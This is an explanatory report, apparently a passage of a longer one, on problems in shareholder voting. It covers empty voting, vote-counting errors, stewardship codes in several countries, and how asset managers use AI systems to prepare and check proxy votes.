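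McGraw Hill's *Empty voting*, a note for finance students, summarizes the case of the hedge fund Perry. In 2004 Perry owned seven million shares of King Pharmaceuticals when another drug company, Mylan Laboratories, agreed to buy King. Mylan's share price fell sharply. Perry then bought 9.9% of Mylan and hedged the whole stake, using contracts that passed the gains and losses on those shares to someone else.

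Suppose Mylan paid $4 a share more than King's market price and overpaid by $400 million in total. Perry would gain $28 million on its King shares. Its 9.9% stake in Mylan would lose about $40 million, but the hedge would cover that loss, so Perry had reason to vote yes. A shareholder with the same stakes and no hedge would lose about $12 million overall and would vote no. Mylan and King abandoned the merger in early 2005, before Perry could cast its votes.

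Borrowing shares is a simpler way than hedging to vote without a stake in the company. A fund that borrows a million shares just before the record date and returns them just after it can still vote them at the meeting. A short seller could even vote for a bad decision and profit when the share price falls.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often votes are separated from ownership. Hu and Black observed in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* that shareholders can often do this without public disclosure. The known cases are mostly large or disputed deals, which attract attention, so they are a poor guide to the total. Not every separation is harmful, as Hu and Black acknowledge.

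An index fund can end up with mixed interests in a merger unintentionally. If it owns 8% of both the buyer and the target and the buyer overpays, the fund loses about as much on its buyer shares as it gains on its target shares. Courts often defer to a merger vote by disinterested shareholders, but this is harder to justify when large voters have stakes in both companies. In *Shareholder Franchise & Transformative Investor Changes*, Hu and Hamermesh (2024) oppose making companies prove that their institutional investors are disinterested. They prefer to presume that these investors are disinterested and let parties rebut the presumption with public data on the institutions' holdings.

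### The Procter & Gamble recount

In 2017 Nelson Peltz, whose fund Trian had invested in Procter & Gamble, ran against a sitting director, Ernesto Zedillo, for a seat on the company's board. The lead changed twice. Trian Partners' *Trian Talks Proxy Plumbing After Peltz's* (2018) put the turnout at nearly two billion shares, about half for each side.

| Count | Leader | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|
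| P&G's preliminary count, October | Zedillo | 6,151,417 |
| Inspector's preliminary count, November | Peltz | about 42,780 |
| Inspector's final count, December | Zedillo | about half a million |

WCPO's *Nelson Peltz lost P&G election by 6 million votes* reported P&G's lead in October, and BloombergQuint's *P&G Climbs After Peltz Scores Surprise Board Victory in Recount* reported that Peltz was ahead in November. This first change of lead is weak evidence of counting errors, because P&G had to estimate the votes that individuals had sent directly to Peltz's fund, Trian, according to The Wall Street Journal's *P&G Apparently Beat Peltz by a Sliver*. The second change, which put P&G back ahead, is stronger evidence. The inspector already had the ballots by then, and further review still moved the margin by more than half a million votes, or about 0.03% of those cast.

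Much of the trouble came from people who voted more than once. Only a shareholder's last card counts, and the two sides sent out more than a dozen mailings between them. Lawyers for both sides argued over individual cards in a review the industry calls the "snake pit". Schorr, speaking for Trian, said in *Opening Remarks* to an SEC committee in 2018 that it was sometimes unclear which card a shareholder had sent last. Majoras, speaking there for P&G, said errors were inevitable when inspectors sorted tens of thousands of cards largely by hand.

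P&G appointed Peltz to the board anyway, citing the close result and the many shareholders who had voted for him (Fortune, *P&G Appoints Activist Investor Nelson Peltz to Board Following Proxy Battle*, 2017).

### T. Rowe Price votes for a deal it opposed

In 2013 Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake offered to buy out the other shareholders of Dell, the computer maker. The asset manager T. Rowe Price thought the price was too low. It wanted a court to set the fair value of its shares, a procedure called appraisal, but Delaware law denies appraisal for shares voted in favour of the merger.

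On 16 July T. Rowe sent ISS instructions to vote against the deal. Dell postponed the meeting three times, and each time a governance specialist at T. Rowe confirmed that the instructions still stood. On 4 September ISS's system created a new ballot for the rescheduled meeting, which replaced the old one and deleted its instructions. T. Rowe's software filled in the new ballot with the firm's default, which was to support any merger that management supported. Nobody on T. Rowe's voting team checked the ballot again. ISS forwarded the votes, and about 31 million shares went in favour of the deal, which T. Rowe had publicly opposed.

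No one noticed for almost a year. In August 2014 eight of the funds filed their public voting records, which showed votes for the buyout, and people began asking T. Rowe why.

The mistake didn't change the outcome. Among shares not held by the buyers' side, 734.0 million were voted in favour and 399.6 million against. Switching 31 million from in favour to against would have lowered support from 64.7% to 62.0%.

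The funds lost their right to an appraisal because of the mistaken vote. The court set the fair value at $17.62 a share, against the $13.75 the buyers paid, according to the National Law Review's *Inadvertent Proxy Voting Instruction Results in Denial of State Law Appraisal Claim*. On 31 million shares, the difference was $120 million before interest. T. Rowe paid about $194 million to compensate its clients. Delaware's Supreme Court overturned the valuation in December 2017, so the funds might have won less in the end.

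Each program in this case worked as its designers intended. The failure was that a default could replace a decision without anyone having to approve the change. AI systems that submit ballots carry the same risk.

### When an error changes something

*Avoiding Hanging Chads in Corporate Voting in 2024* (Washington, 2024) reports that tabulators refused 0.10% of shares at 2,499 meetings in the year to June 2023, down from 0.16% in a 2021 trial. The figure is not independent, because Broadridge counted the votes at those meetings and Washington chairs a committee that oversees Broadridge's work. It also leaves out votes that someone entered wrongly, such as T. Rowe's.

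At a meeting as large as P&G's, 0.10% would be about two million shares, four times the final margin of half a million. To change the winner, at least 1.25 million of those refused votes would have to favour the loser. An error of that size makes no difference to an average pay vote, which passes with 92%.

Close votes are rare, but a counting error can matter even when it doesn't change the result, because boards and proxy advisors respond to the size of a protest. In 2008, Yahoo announced that its directors had won comfortably. An investor who, with a related fund, controlled about 16% of the shares doubted the figures and asked for a check. *Elephant in the Boardroom?* (Barrett, 2009) reports that about 20% of the total vote had been miscounted. The directors kept their seats, but opposition to the chief executive, Jerry Yang, was about a third of the vote, more than double the first figure.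 A small shareholder could not have spotted the error, because the totals would not show whether their own votes were missing.

### Repairing the system

Kahan and Rock (2008), in *The Hanging Chads of Corporate Voting*, sorted the failures into problems of complexity, ownership and misaligned interests. T. Rowe's lost instruction belongs to the first group, Rosa's lent shares to the second and Perry's hedge to the third. Kahan and Rock blamed the system of holding shares through intermediaries, and predicted that voting would stay "noisy, imprecise and disturbingly opaque" unless someone rebuilt that system. But the same system makes trading fast and cheap, so few people in the industry want to give it up to count a few close votes more accurately.

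The industry has added checks. Broridge now compares brokers' records with DTC's soon after the record date, which leaves time to correct over-votes. It also offers end-to-end vote confirmation, which tells investors that the tabulator received and counted their votes. Confirmation covered 100 companies in the 2021 trial and 4,986 meetings in the year to June 2023, nearly every uncontested meeting of a US operating company.

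It did not cover contested meetings, where the count is most likely to be close. Registered shares are the main obstacle to confirming votes at these meetings. They make up only about 5% of the votes in the largest contests, but each side collects its own proxy cards and often keeps them until the polls close. Washington thinks confirmation would be possible if both sides agreed to send the inspector the votes they collect as they come in. Otherwise regulators would probably have to require it.

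Vote confirmation also can't detect a mistaken instruction. T. Rowe would have received confirmation that its votes for the buyout had arrived, and someone who read that message before the meeting might have corrected the votes.

Tokenised shares, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common), could go further. If a company used such a ledger as its official register, it could see every investor and collect votes directly, with no omnibus proxy and no brokers' totals to reconcile. But a token that only represents a claim on a share at DTC would leave the present chain in place. The pilot that the SEC's staff cleared in December 2025 works this way. DTC can issue tokens for shares it already holds, and Cede & Co. remains the registered owner. Even an official register on a blockchain would not prevent empty voting, since an investor could hedge or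 lend a tokenised share like any other.

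## Have stewardship codes made investors better owners?

An accurate vote count is of limited use if investors have given their votes little thought. Since 2010 Britain, Japan and other countries have published stewardship codes, which are principles for how institutional investors should monitor companies, talk to them and vote. Investors now report much more than they did, and in some countries they have voted against powerful executives. There is less evidence that companies are better run as a result.

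### How a code works

Signing a stewardship code is usually voluntary. Most signatories are asset managers, pension funds and insurers, but proxy advisors sign too. ISS, for example, reports under the Japanese code in *Japan's Stewardship Code (third revision)* (2025). The United States has no government code and relies mainly on fiduciary duties.

Japan's stewardship code uses "comply or explain". *Revision of the Stewardship Code* (2025), from Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, says the code is not legally binding and that an investor may decline a principle that doesn't suit it if it gives a sufficient reason. For example, a manager that holds only government bonds could explain that it has no votes to cast. Britain's code has used "apply and explain" since 2020, which means signatories accept every principle and describe how they put it into practice.

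Suppose a manager has four stewardship staff and holds shares in 3,000 companies. Under a "comply or explain" code, it could state that it monitors its companies and link to a policy. Under an "apply and explain" code, it should say which companies it talked to, what it asked for and what happened. Neither kind of code sets a minimum number of staff or requires the manager to vote against any director.

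Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reads the stewardship reports and decides who goes on its list of signatories. In the first round under the 2020 code, it accepted 125 of 189 applicants. It doesn't fine the others, who can improve their reports and apply again. Rejection hurts mainly if pension funds prefer managers on the list.

Joining the Japanese list is easier. The Financial Services Agency adds investors once they give notice that they accept the code, according to its *Finalisation of Japan’s Stewardship Code (Third revision)* (2025). Mondo Visione, a financial news service, reports 350 institutions on the list at the end of 2025. The agency leaves it largely to clients to judge how well these institutions practise stewardship.

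### Britain asks for outcomes, then for shorter reports

The FRC published the first British code in July 2010, after a financial crisis in which shareholders had done little to restrain the banks they owned. Signatories mostly published policy statements. In 2016 the FRC began sorting signatories into tiers by the quality of their statements, which still showed little about what investors had done.

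In 2018 the government asked Sir John Kingman, chairman of the insurer Legal & General, to review the FRC. He called the code a "major and well-intentioned intervention" but "not effective in practice", as quoted by the law blog Corporate Law and Governance (2018). He wanted it to focus on outcomes instead of policy statements, according to Mondaq's *FRC publishes final report of the Kingman review*. He wrote that if the code went on producing boilerplate, the government should seriously consider abolishing it. Martin Webster of the law firm Pinsent Masons described the redraft that followed as the FRC's last chance to save the code.

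| Version | What signatories report | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, revised 2012 | A statement of policy, on a comply-or-explain basis | First code |
| 2020 | A yearly report on activities and outcomes, on an apply-and-explain basis | Covers assets other than shares, and environmental and social issues |
| 2026 | A yearly report on activities and outcomes, and a policy disclosure every four years | Fewer principles and shorter reports |

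The 2020 version partly answered Kingman's objection, because signatories now had to describe results and could fail. But signatories choose which results to describe. A manager that talked to 500 companies can report only the five that changed course, and a reader can't tell whether those five would have changed anyway.

Under the current *UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, signatories still report their activities and outcomes every year but describe their governance and resources only once every four years. The Financial Reporting Council's *FRC overhauls the investor stewardship code to focus on value creation* estimates that reports could shrink by 20% to 30% without losing quality. Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition* reports that 2026 is a transition year, in which the FRC does not immediately assess reports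 and existing signatories keep their status.

Linklaters' *FRC issues new streamlined Stewardship Code 2026* links the changes to a wish to make Britain more competitive by cutting obligations. Critics object more to the definition of stewardship. In 2020 the FRC defined it as creating value for clients in a way that leads to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society. When the FRC removed those wider benefits from the definition, the proxy advisor PIRC called it a "step in the wrong direction", according to Simmons & Simmons' *FRC publishes revised UK Stewardship Code 2026*. Mondaq's *Financial Reporting Council publishes the UK Stewardship Code 2026* explains that the FRC has since moved the wording closer to section 172 of the Companies Act. That section requires company directors to consider the community and the environment while working for shareholders, so PIRC's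 objection is now somewhat weaker.

The new code is stricter in one respect. Pensions Age's *FRC unveils updated UK Stewardship Code for 2026* reports that the code includes, for the first time, principles written specifically for proxy advisors.

### Japan wants companies to earn more

Japan's code dates from February 2014 and grew out of the government's plan to revive the economy. Its stated aim is to promote companies' sustainable growth "through investment and dialogue". Many Japanese companies earned low returns, held a lot of cash and owned shares in one another. These cross-shareholdings protect managers, because companies seldom vote against the management of their business partners.

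The 2017 revision of Japan's Stewardship Code asked investors to publish how they voted on each item at each company. Many Japanese asset managers belong to banks or insurers that do business with the companies whose shares they vote, and publishing the votes makes it easier to see whether a manager goes easy on its parent's customers. The 2020 revision extended the code to other asset classes, asked investors to consider sustainability and set expectations for proxy advisors.

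In 2025 Japan's regulator mainly trimmed its stewardship code, but it made two additions. One encourages investors to approach a company together, and the other calls on them to tell a company how many of its shares they hold when it asks. Because shares are held through a chain of custodians, a company that wants to know who directs its votes has to commission a survey that can take two months or more, according to Sustainable Investor's *Japan Stewardship Code Changes Invite Better Engagement*.

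### A pension fund that pays for stewardship

The Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), which invests the reserves of Japan's public pensions, has done more than the regulator to give Japan's stewardship code force. It held about ¥258 trillion ($1.6 trillion) at the end of 2024 and owns 6.4% of the Japanese stock market. Japanese law doesn't let it pick shares or deal with companies directly, so it works through outside managers, mostly passive ones.

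GPIF grades those managers on stewardship as well as on cost and how closely they track the index. Since 2017 it has collected records of their meetings with companies. It also requires them to vote on nearly every proposal, whereas the SEC has moved in the opposite direction in the United States.

GPIF paid its passive managers less than 0.01% of assets a year in 2020, so they have the same weak incentive as US index managers. *Universal Owner and Impact of Its Engagement Program* (Shibata and Suzuki, 2026) calculates that a 1% gain across the Japanese market would earn GPIF more than ¥600 billion. At the 2020 rate, its managers would together collect less than about ¥60 million a year of that gain.

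In 2018 GPIF therefore began paying selected passive managers separately for "engagement", meaning talks aimed at changing something at a company. It started with Asset Management One (AM One) and Fidelity's Japanese arm, and added Sumitomo Mitsui Trust and Resona in 2021. Each manager proposes goals and yearly milestones, and GPIF reviews progress before renewing the contract. Fidelity, for example, concentrates on companies worth at least ¥1 trillion whose value it thinks could rise by 50%.

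AM One divides each engagement into eight stages, from identifying an issue to completing the work. *Does Paying Passive Managers to Engage Improve ESG Performance?* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly 40% of engagements with repeated contact had reached the last two stages by March 2022. However, AM One scores its own progress, and the researchers ask whether it moved quickly because it had picked uncontroversial issues.

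### How GPIF's managers vote

GPIF's *Stewardship Activities Report 2025-2026* (2026) adds up its managers' votes at Japanese companies from April to June 2025. They opposed 9.2% of management's proposals, including 10% of director nominations. They opposed 397 of 411 votes on poison pills, and all but five of 369 on retirement bonuses for directors. They supported only 6.4% of shareholder proposals. (The totals count each fund's vote separately, so one proposal can appear many times.)

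These managers follow published policies firmly where a rule is easy to state. But the figures don't show what the code changed, because they aren't compared with the years before it. Some of the change may have happened without a vote, since many companies dropped their poison pills during the period Shibata and Suzuki studied. GPIF tested whether its managers vote differently at companies where they have a conflict of interest, and found no consistent difference. That is reassuring, although the managers knew their votes were public.

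Investors' published voting policies can threaten even a well-known executive's position. In March 2023 Fujio Mitarai, who had led the camera maker Canon for most of three decades, kept his board seat with only 50.59% of the vote after investors objected to an all-male board. Canon nominated a woman the following year. The code helped make such policies normal, but proxy advisors had adopted similar ones, so the code was not solely responsible.

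Any effect on voting in Britain is even harder to isolate. Parliament gave shareholders a binding vote on pay policy in 2013, three years after the first code, so either change could explain a rise in opposition.

### Did the companies change?

The best evidence comes from GPIF's programme, because its records show which companies asset managers talked to in private. Both main studies use difference-in-differences. If the average score of companies that had meetings rises from 2.0 to 2.8, while the score of similar companies without meetings rises from 1.8 to 2.3, the estimated effect of the meetings is 0.3, the difference between the two increases. This estimate is valid only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the meetings.

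Becht and colleagues studied AM One's engagements with large and medium-sized companies, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the rating firms FTSE and MSCI. FTSE's scores rose significantly more at companies AM One had engaged, especially those with low environmental scores. MSCI's scores hardly moved.

The disagreement matters because FTSE relies on published information and gives a company zero for anything it doesn't disclose, so a company can raise its score by publishing facts it used to keep to itself. MSCI adds its own research and changes the weight of each topic, and in two case studies it gave little weight to some topics AM One had raised. Engagement clearly improved disclosure, but the evidence that it improved conduct is weaker.

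Shibata and Suzuki studied a much larger sample of 26,792 engagements by 21 funds between 2017 and 2022. They matched engaged companies with others of similar size, industry and finances, and compared measures such as profitability, carbon emissions and the number of independent directors. Of 334 usable estimates, 56 showed a significant improvement and one a significant deterioration. If engagement had no effect, about 17 estimates would still be significant at the usual 5% level, and roughly half of those would be improvements. So the programme probably achieved something, though many of the estimates overlap and most showed no significant effect.

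After talks about boards, companies appointed more independent directors, and their market value rose 6% relative to the comparison group. After talks about cross-shareholdings, companies reduced them. After talks about climate change, companies cut emissions from the electricity they bought, relative to their size, but not emissions from their own operations. Shibata and Suzuki suggest that this is because switching to a green supplier is much faster than rebuilding a factory.

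Two things weaken the results. Managers had engaged nearly all of the 100 largest companies, which left only smaller ones for comparison. GPIF also has an interest in the findings, and one current and one former employee supplied the data. Both were co-authors until conflict-of-interest rules barred them from co-authorship.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange has also been asking companies to pay more attention to their cost of capital and share price. GPIF's managers told the fund that even their successes usually had several causes, including the exchange's request and the chief executive's own views. In a GPIF survey, nearly 90% of the companies that replied said talks with investors had led them to change something, but only 37% of those asked replied.

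More intensive engagement may achieve more. *Paying Passive Managers to Engage?*, by Becht, Franks and colleagues, studied Governance for Owners Japan, a specialist firm that negotiates privately with companies on behalf of investors. When a company announced a change the firm had sought, its shares returned about 2.6% more than expected over eleven trading days. This supports paying specialists to engage with a few companies, but it isn't evidence that a code open to hundreds of institutions works.

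### South Korea and Singapore

In *Global Shareholder Stewardship* (2022), the law professors Dionysia Katelouzou and Dan Puchniak compare the codes of many countries. They find that Britain's code became the model for much of the world, although it assumes that institutions together own most of a company. In much of Asia, a family or the state has control, so institutions can't outvote the controlling shareholder however seriously they take their duties.

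South Korea shows that a code can still matter if a large investor acts on it. The National Pension Service signed the code in 2018, after a court convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund to support a merger of two Samsung companies. In March 2019 the fund voted against Cho Yang-ho, the chairman of Korean Air. He won about 64% of the vote but needed two thirds, so the fund's stake of more than 11% was enough to decide the result. His family kept control of the group. The country has since turned to legislation, and Manifest's *Corporate Governance Japan Korea* reports overwhelming support in the National Assembly for a bill to protect minority shareholders.

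Singapore's 2016 code is much weaker. Investors can declare support for it without reporting how they apply it. Puchniak and Samantha Tang have argued that it suits a country whose largest companies have state or family owners, because it signals good governance without threatening those owners' control.

### AI in the codes

AI is not among the main changes in the latest British or Japanese code, but some existing principles apply to it. Japan's fifth principle says a voting policy should not be only a mechanical checklist, and its seventh says investors need the skills to judge the companies they own. GRC Report's *Japan Rewrites Its Corporate Governance Code With Boards, Not Box-Ticking, in Mind* describes how Japan's separate code for companies includes a wider list of risks for boards to manage. An investor could use that list to ask how directors supervise the company's AI systems.

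GPIF's managers already use AI for stewardship. Resona scores companies' annual reports with its own system, discusses the scores with the companies and reports the changes to GPIF. The average score of the 70 companies it can compare has risen since 2021. However, a company could raise its score by writing a better report without being better run.

GPIF says it pays close attention to managers' use of AI. It requires managers to make the final voting decision themselves instead of mechanically following a proxy advisor. It wrote that rule with ISS and Glass Lewis in mind, but a manager would struggle to meet it if an AI system submitted ballots nobody had read.

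## How do investors use AI to decide votes?

AI-assisted voting is the use of AI to gather research, apply a voting policy, recommend a vote or cast it. The asset managers known to do this use AI mainly to read documents and prepare votes, and people still make the decisions, at least formally. How much those people decide in practice depends on the system's design and how long they have to check its output.

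### From a filing to a ballot

Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that sell them. One of them, Tumelo, has an AI research tool called ProxyBeacon. *AI and the Future of Proxy Research*, by Tumelo co-founder Will Goodwin, explains how the tool reads company documents, and Goodwin's *AI in Stewardship* covers the rules, checks and records around it.

Suppose a manager's policy is to vote against any director who sits on more than four boards, and a company nominates Helen Marsh, who sits on five.

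1. The software collects the company's proxy statement and other filings, in Tumelo's case within an hour of publication. If the company later announces that Marsh is leaving one board and the software misses the update, its recommendation will be out of date. Comparing the date of the source with the company's latest filing would reveal this.
2. It extracts facts, such as Marsh's five seats, from text, tables and images. It might misread a table or credit her with a namesake's seat. A reader can catch the mistake if each fact links to the page it came from.
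3. It retrieves the passages and the voting rule that apply to this item. A language model then answers only from those passages, not from what it learned in training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Too many passages can bury the relevant one, and the software might pick a rule meant for another country. The citations would show both errors.
4. It drafts a recommendation. In Goodwin's design, the language model doesn't apply the rule. Ordinary code does, so the same facts always produce the same answer. That doesn't work for a rule such as "support the proposal if it is material to the company", which calls for judgement. Different models may answer it differently, as running two of them would show.
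5. It flags exceptions. ProxyBeacon marks an item "Refer" instead of "For" or "Against" when a person should decide. A second AI model can also check each citation against its source. The dangerous mistake here is a wrong answer with no flag, which comes to light only if someone checks a sample of unflagged items.
6. An analyst reviews the recommendation. People under time pressure tend to accept what a computer proposes, a habit called automation bias. Analysts who almost never change a recommendation may have fallen into it, or the system may be very accurate. The manager could find out by planting a few known errors.
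7. The system submits the ballot through the fund's custodian. T. Rowe Price's vote on the Dell buyout went wrong at this step. Vote confirmation can reveal such an error, but only if someone reads it before the meeting.
8. It stores the rule, the facts, the source and the name of whoever submitted or edited the vote. If it stores only an approval, nobody can later reconstruct the reason, and the gap may go unnoticed until a client or regulator asks.

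Ordinary code applies the rule consistently, but it can't correct a wrong fact. If Marsh has four seats and the software counts five, the code will vote against her in every fund that uses the policy.

Goodwin would also keep the language model away from vote submission and the permanent records. The model could take only a fixed set of actions, such as reading filings and writing notes, and the manager could withdraw permission for any of them.

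### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the fund business of the bank JPMorgan Chase, replaced its proxy advisors in stages. In the 2025 season its investment and stewardship staff stopped seeing the advisors' recommendations. In January 2026 the press reported that an internal memo had announced an AI platform called Proxy IQ, which would analyse data from more than 3,000 US annual meetings. According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, the memo claimed that the firm was the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisors for US votes. The firm's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) gives 1 April 2026 as the date it stops using outside research and data for US companies, except for conflicts of interest and cases where regulation requires it to delegate the vote.

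J.P. Morgan Asset Management still relies on outside voting services more than the first reports suggested. Under its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), these services administer its voting instructions for every company and may decide the vote when only certain index-tracking portfolios hold the shares. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* had reported that the change also eliminated the advisors' vote-management services. An in-house system that makes research cheap could help index funds most, but outsiders may still decide some of their votes.

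JPMorgan's written policy settles many items in advance. For others, such as executive pay, mergers and contested elections, an employee called the proxy administrator decides whether to consult the portfolio managers or vote based on past experience. Portfolio managers can also recommend departing from a fixed rule, and each team may vote its own clients' shares differently. JPMorgan split its votes on 2,198 proposals in 2025, about 2% of the total. For example, some JPMorgan teams supported Goldman Sachs's pay plan because Goldman risked losing its chief operating officer, while others opposed it because of the award to the chief executive.

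It isn't clear how much Proxy IQ does to prepare these decisions. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says AI helps it assess filings, aggregate data and summarize research. In *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Proxy IQ also gives portfolio managers recommendations. In describing the change, JPMorgan does not name the AI model, give an error rate or say how often staff overrule the system. The section of its guidelines on how it votes does not mention AI.

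The results of Proxy IQ's first season will be hard to interpret. In 2025 JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide and opposed management on about 10.5% of them. Comparable totals for 2026 should appear in its stewardship report in spring 2027. A change could come from different proposals or a new policy as easily as from Proxy IQ, and 2025 is an imperfect baseline because staff had already stopped seeing the advisors' recommendations. A better test would use the votes that mutual funds have to publish. If JPMorgan's funds changed how they vote on similar items in the United States but not abroad, where staff may still read outside research, Proxy IQ would be a likelier cause.

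Proxy IQ has not led to a smaller stewardship team so far. JPMorgan added seven people in 2025, which brought the team to 31.

There is little evidence that other managers have followed. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026) says that Wells Fargo, like JPMorgan, uses AI to guide its votes, but gives no details of Wells Fargo's system. Brutian and Beigi's *AI and the Fiduciary Test* (2026) says that a few of the world's largest managers have announced internal AI voting tools, but doesn't name them.

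### What the vendors sell

Glass Lewis plans to use AI to produce the separate research perspectives that will replace its benchmark. Two of its executives, Arik Brutian and Kaveh Beigi, describe a system that assesses how well a board oversees a risk when the evidence is scattered across an annual report, committee charters and investor presentations. The AI picks out relevant passages, reasons from them using rules written by Glass Lewis's analysts, and justifies each conclusion. Analysts can see which passages it used, change the rules and override its findings, and they review high-stakes findings before clients receive them.

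Their paper distinguishes this approach from systems in which people only check finished recommendations. The distinction is useful because an analyst who sees only the output can't easily tell when the system looked for the wrong thing. In one of their examples, the board of a medical device company invited rival bids after shareholders resisted the first offer to buy it, and none came. A system that checked whether the board had sought other bids would have found that it had. But the first buyer had a right to see any rival's full proposal and four days to respond, which Glass Lewis thought would discourage anyone else from bidding, so it recommended a vote against the sale.

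Each paper promotes its vendor's products. Goodwin argues that managers should buy dependable voting infrastructure, which Tumelo sells, and let a general AI model do the rest. Brutian and Beigi argue that long experience in governance research, which Glass Lewis has, is decisive. Goodwin also criticizes proxy advisors for earning money from the companies they judge, a criticism that applies more to ISS than to Glass Lewis.

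Brutian and Beigi also overstate the legal case for their approach. They say the SEC expects more than a review of AI output, but Daly's speech on the subject did not commit the SEC to any standard. They also cite the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not appear to include shareholder voting, and the EU has since moved the deadline to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

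ISS's platform can already submit ballots that nobody at the client has reviewed. If AI drafted the recommendations, the client's process would look the same.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

People who own shares directly can ask a general chatbot how to vote them. Savers in an index fund usually don't get a ballot, but they could use a chatbot to compare the voting policies the fund lets them choose from.

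A chatbot's answer depends on what the shareholder supplies. Without the proxy statement, the chatbot may rely on old training data or on a web search that finds last year's ballot or the board's campaign letter. Goodwin warns that even with the document, general models give plausible answers that are not consistently accurate. He sells a competing product, but the warning is reasonable because a proxy statement can run to more than a hundred pages.

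An asset manager's AI system applies a written voting policy, but most individual investors don't have one. Someone who asks a chatbot only "how should I vote?" therefore lets it choose the criteria as well as find the facts. It's safer to ask for the main arguments on each side, with page numbers, and then decide.

Still, many individual shareholders would not vote at all without AI. A chatbot that explained a contested item in two minutes could lead some of them to vote, and they would at least consider that item, which Exxon Mobil's standing instruction doesn't require.

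### Four degrees of delegation

Investors can delegate more or less of a vote to AI:

- Summarising: AI collects and condenses the evidence, and a person forms a view on each item.
- Recommending: AI proposes a vote on each item, and a person approves or changes it.
- Voting by exception: the system submits routine votes itself, and people look only at the items it flags.
- Unreviewed voting: the system casts every vote, and nobody looks at any item beforehand.

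| System | Degree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Proxy IQ | Summarising, probably recommending | J.P. Morgan Asset Management confirms the first; press reports describe the second |
| Wells Fargo | Summarising or recommending | Paul, Weiss says only that AI guides votes |
| Tumelo's ProxyBeacon | Recommending, or voting by exception if the client reads only "Refer" items | Goodwin, describing his own product |
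| Glass Lewis's AI research | Recommending | Brutian and Beigi, describing their own product |
| Resona's scoring of annual reports | Summarising, for talks with companies | GPIF's account of its managers |
| A shareholder using a chatbot | Summarising or recommending | Depends on the question |

None of this evidence describes an asset manager that lets AI cast votes unreviewed. The AI representatives that Fulay and colleagues propose for savers would cast votes this way, and a manager could let AI do the same just by leaving automatic submission switched on.

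A manager can also delegate more than it intended. If analysts approve every AI recommendation without opening the sources, the system is in effect deciding the votes, even though it was designed only to recommend. The written policy would stay the same, so the problem would be visible only in how often analysts change recommendations and how long they spend on each item.

Greater delegation also affects companies. A proxy advisor gives its report to hundreds of clients, and the company can publish a reply, but a manager's internal analysis is private. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, imagines an AI system that blames a board's chair for a scandal involving someone with the same name. The board learns of the mistake only from the vote. Her case is hypothetical, and a company can reach JPMorgan's staff about a big vote. The staff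 met Tesla four times before voting for Elon Musk's pay award. The risk is greater for a small company with a routine ballot, because few investors would call about it.

Paul, Weiss expects the two sides in a proxy contest to rely less on letters to shareholders and argue more about which data and measures investors' systems should use. The firm also expects funds at the same manager to vote differently more often. JPMorgan's funds had already split their votes before Proxy IQ.

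### How long a person has for each item

Goodwin says a large investor may vote at 6,000 or more meetings in one proxy season. At about ten items each, that makes 60,000 items. A team of 40 people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would have about 19 minutes per item if it did nothing else. If half its time went to talking to companies, reporting to clients and other work, it would have just under 10 minutes.

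Now suppose AI drafts all the recommendations and flags a tenth of the items as exceptions.

| How the team reviews | Minutes per unflagged item | Minutes per flagged item |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every item | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| A quick check of unflagged items | 2 | 78 |
| Flagged items only | 0 | 96 |

Flagging saves a lot of time, but skipping the quick check of unflagged items adds only 18 minutes for each flagged one. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason for voting by exception over the whole season, but a better one in the busiest weeks. If a third of the meetings fell in a single fortnight, the team would have less than five minutes an item. It would have 30 minutes for each flagged item if it still did the quick check on the others, and 48 if it skipped them.

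Two minutes is enough to compare Helen Marsh's five board seats with the page that lists them, but not to judge a pay plan, so the quick check would catch wrong facts more often than bad judgement. The team could also pick 500 unflagged items at random and spend 20 minutes on each, which would take less than 2% of its available time. If 1% of the unflagged recommendations were wrong, the team would expect to find about five errors. It could then estimate that roughly 540 of its unflagged votes were wrong, but it would still have to find the others before voting.

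## How accurate are AI voting recommendations?

A stewardship team that checks a sample of its AI's recommendations for errors first has to decide what counts as an error. A recommendation could be wrong because it disagrees with a proxy advisor, breaks the investor's written policy, fails to predict how shareholders vote, or makes the company less valuable. The same recommendation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose Helen Marsh sits on five boards, a pension fund's policy allows four, and the fund's AI recommends a vote against her. That recommendation follows the policy, even if a proxy advisor supports her and most shareholders vote for her.

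| Measure | The facts | Is "against" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a proxy advisor | The advisor's benchmark allows five boards | No |
| Fidelity to the written policy | The fund allows four | Yes |
| Prediction of the vote | She wins with 94% | No |
| Effect on the company's value | She is the only director who understands its main product | Probably not |

The AI did what the fund asked, but a researcher who compared it only with the advisor would record a mistake.

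### A language model with ISS's rulebook

*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) tested whether a language model given ISS's published guidelines makes the same recommendations as ISS. The study used 5,185 shareholder proposals from US company meetings between 2009 and 2021, excluding any that management supported. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's statement against it. The model had to answer "for" or "against" without an explanation.

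The AI model's answers matched ISS's recommendation on 71.7% of the proposals. Lee and Souther then added the ISS guideline for that type of proposal, which they could find for 4,566 of the 5,185, and the match rate was 75.0%. They chose shareholder proposals because the proxy statement prints both sides' arguments. But these are a small part of what investors vote on, so the test provides little evidence about votes on pay plans or directors.

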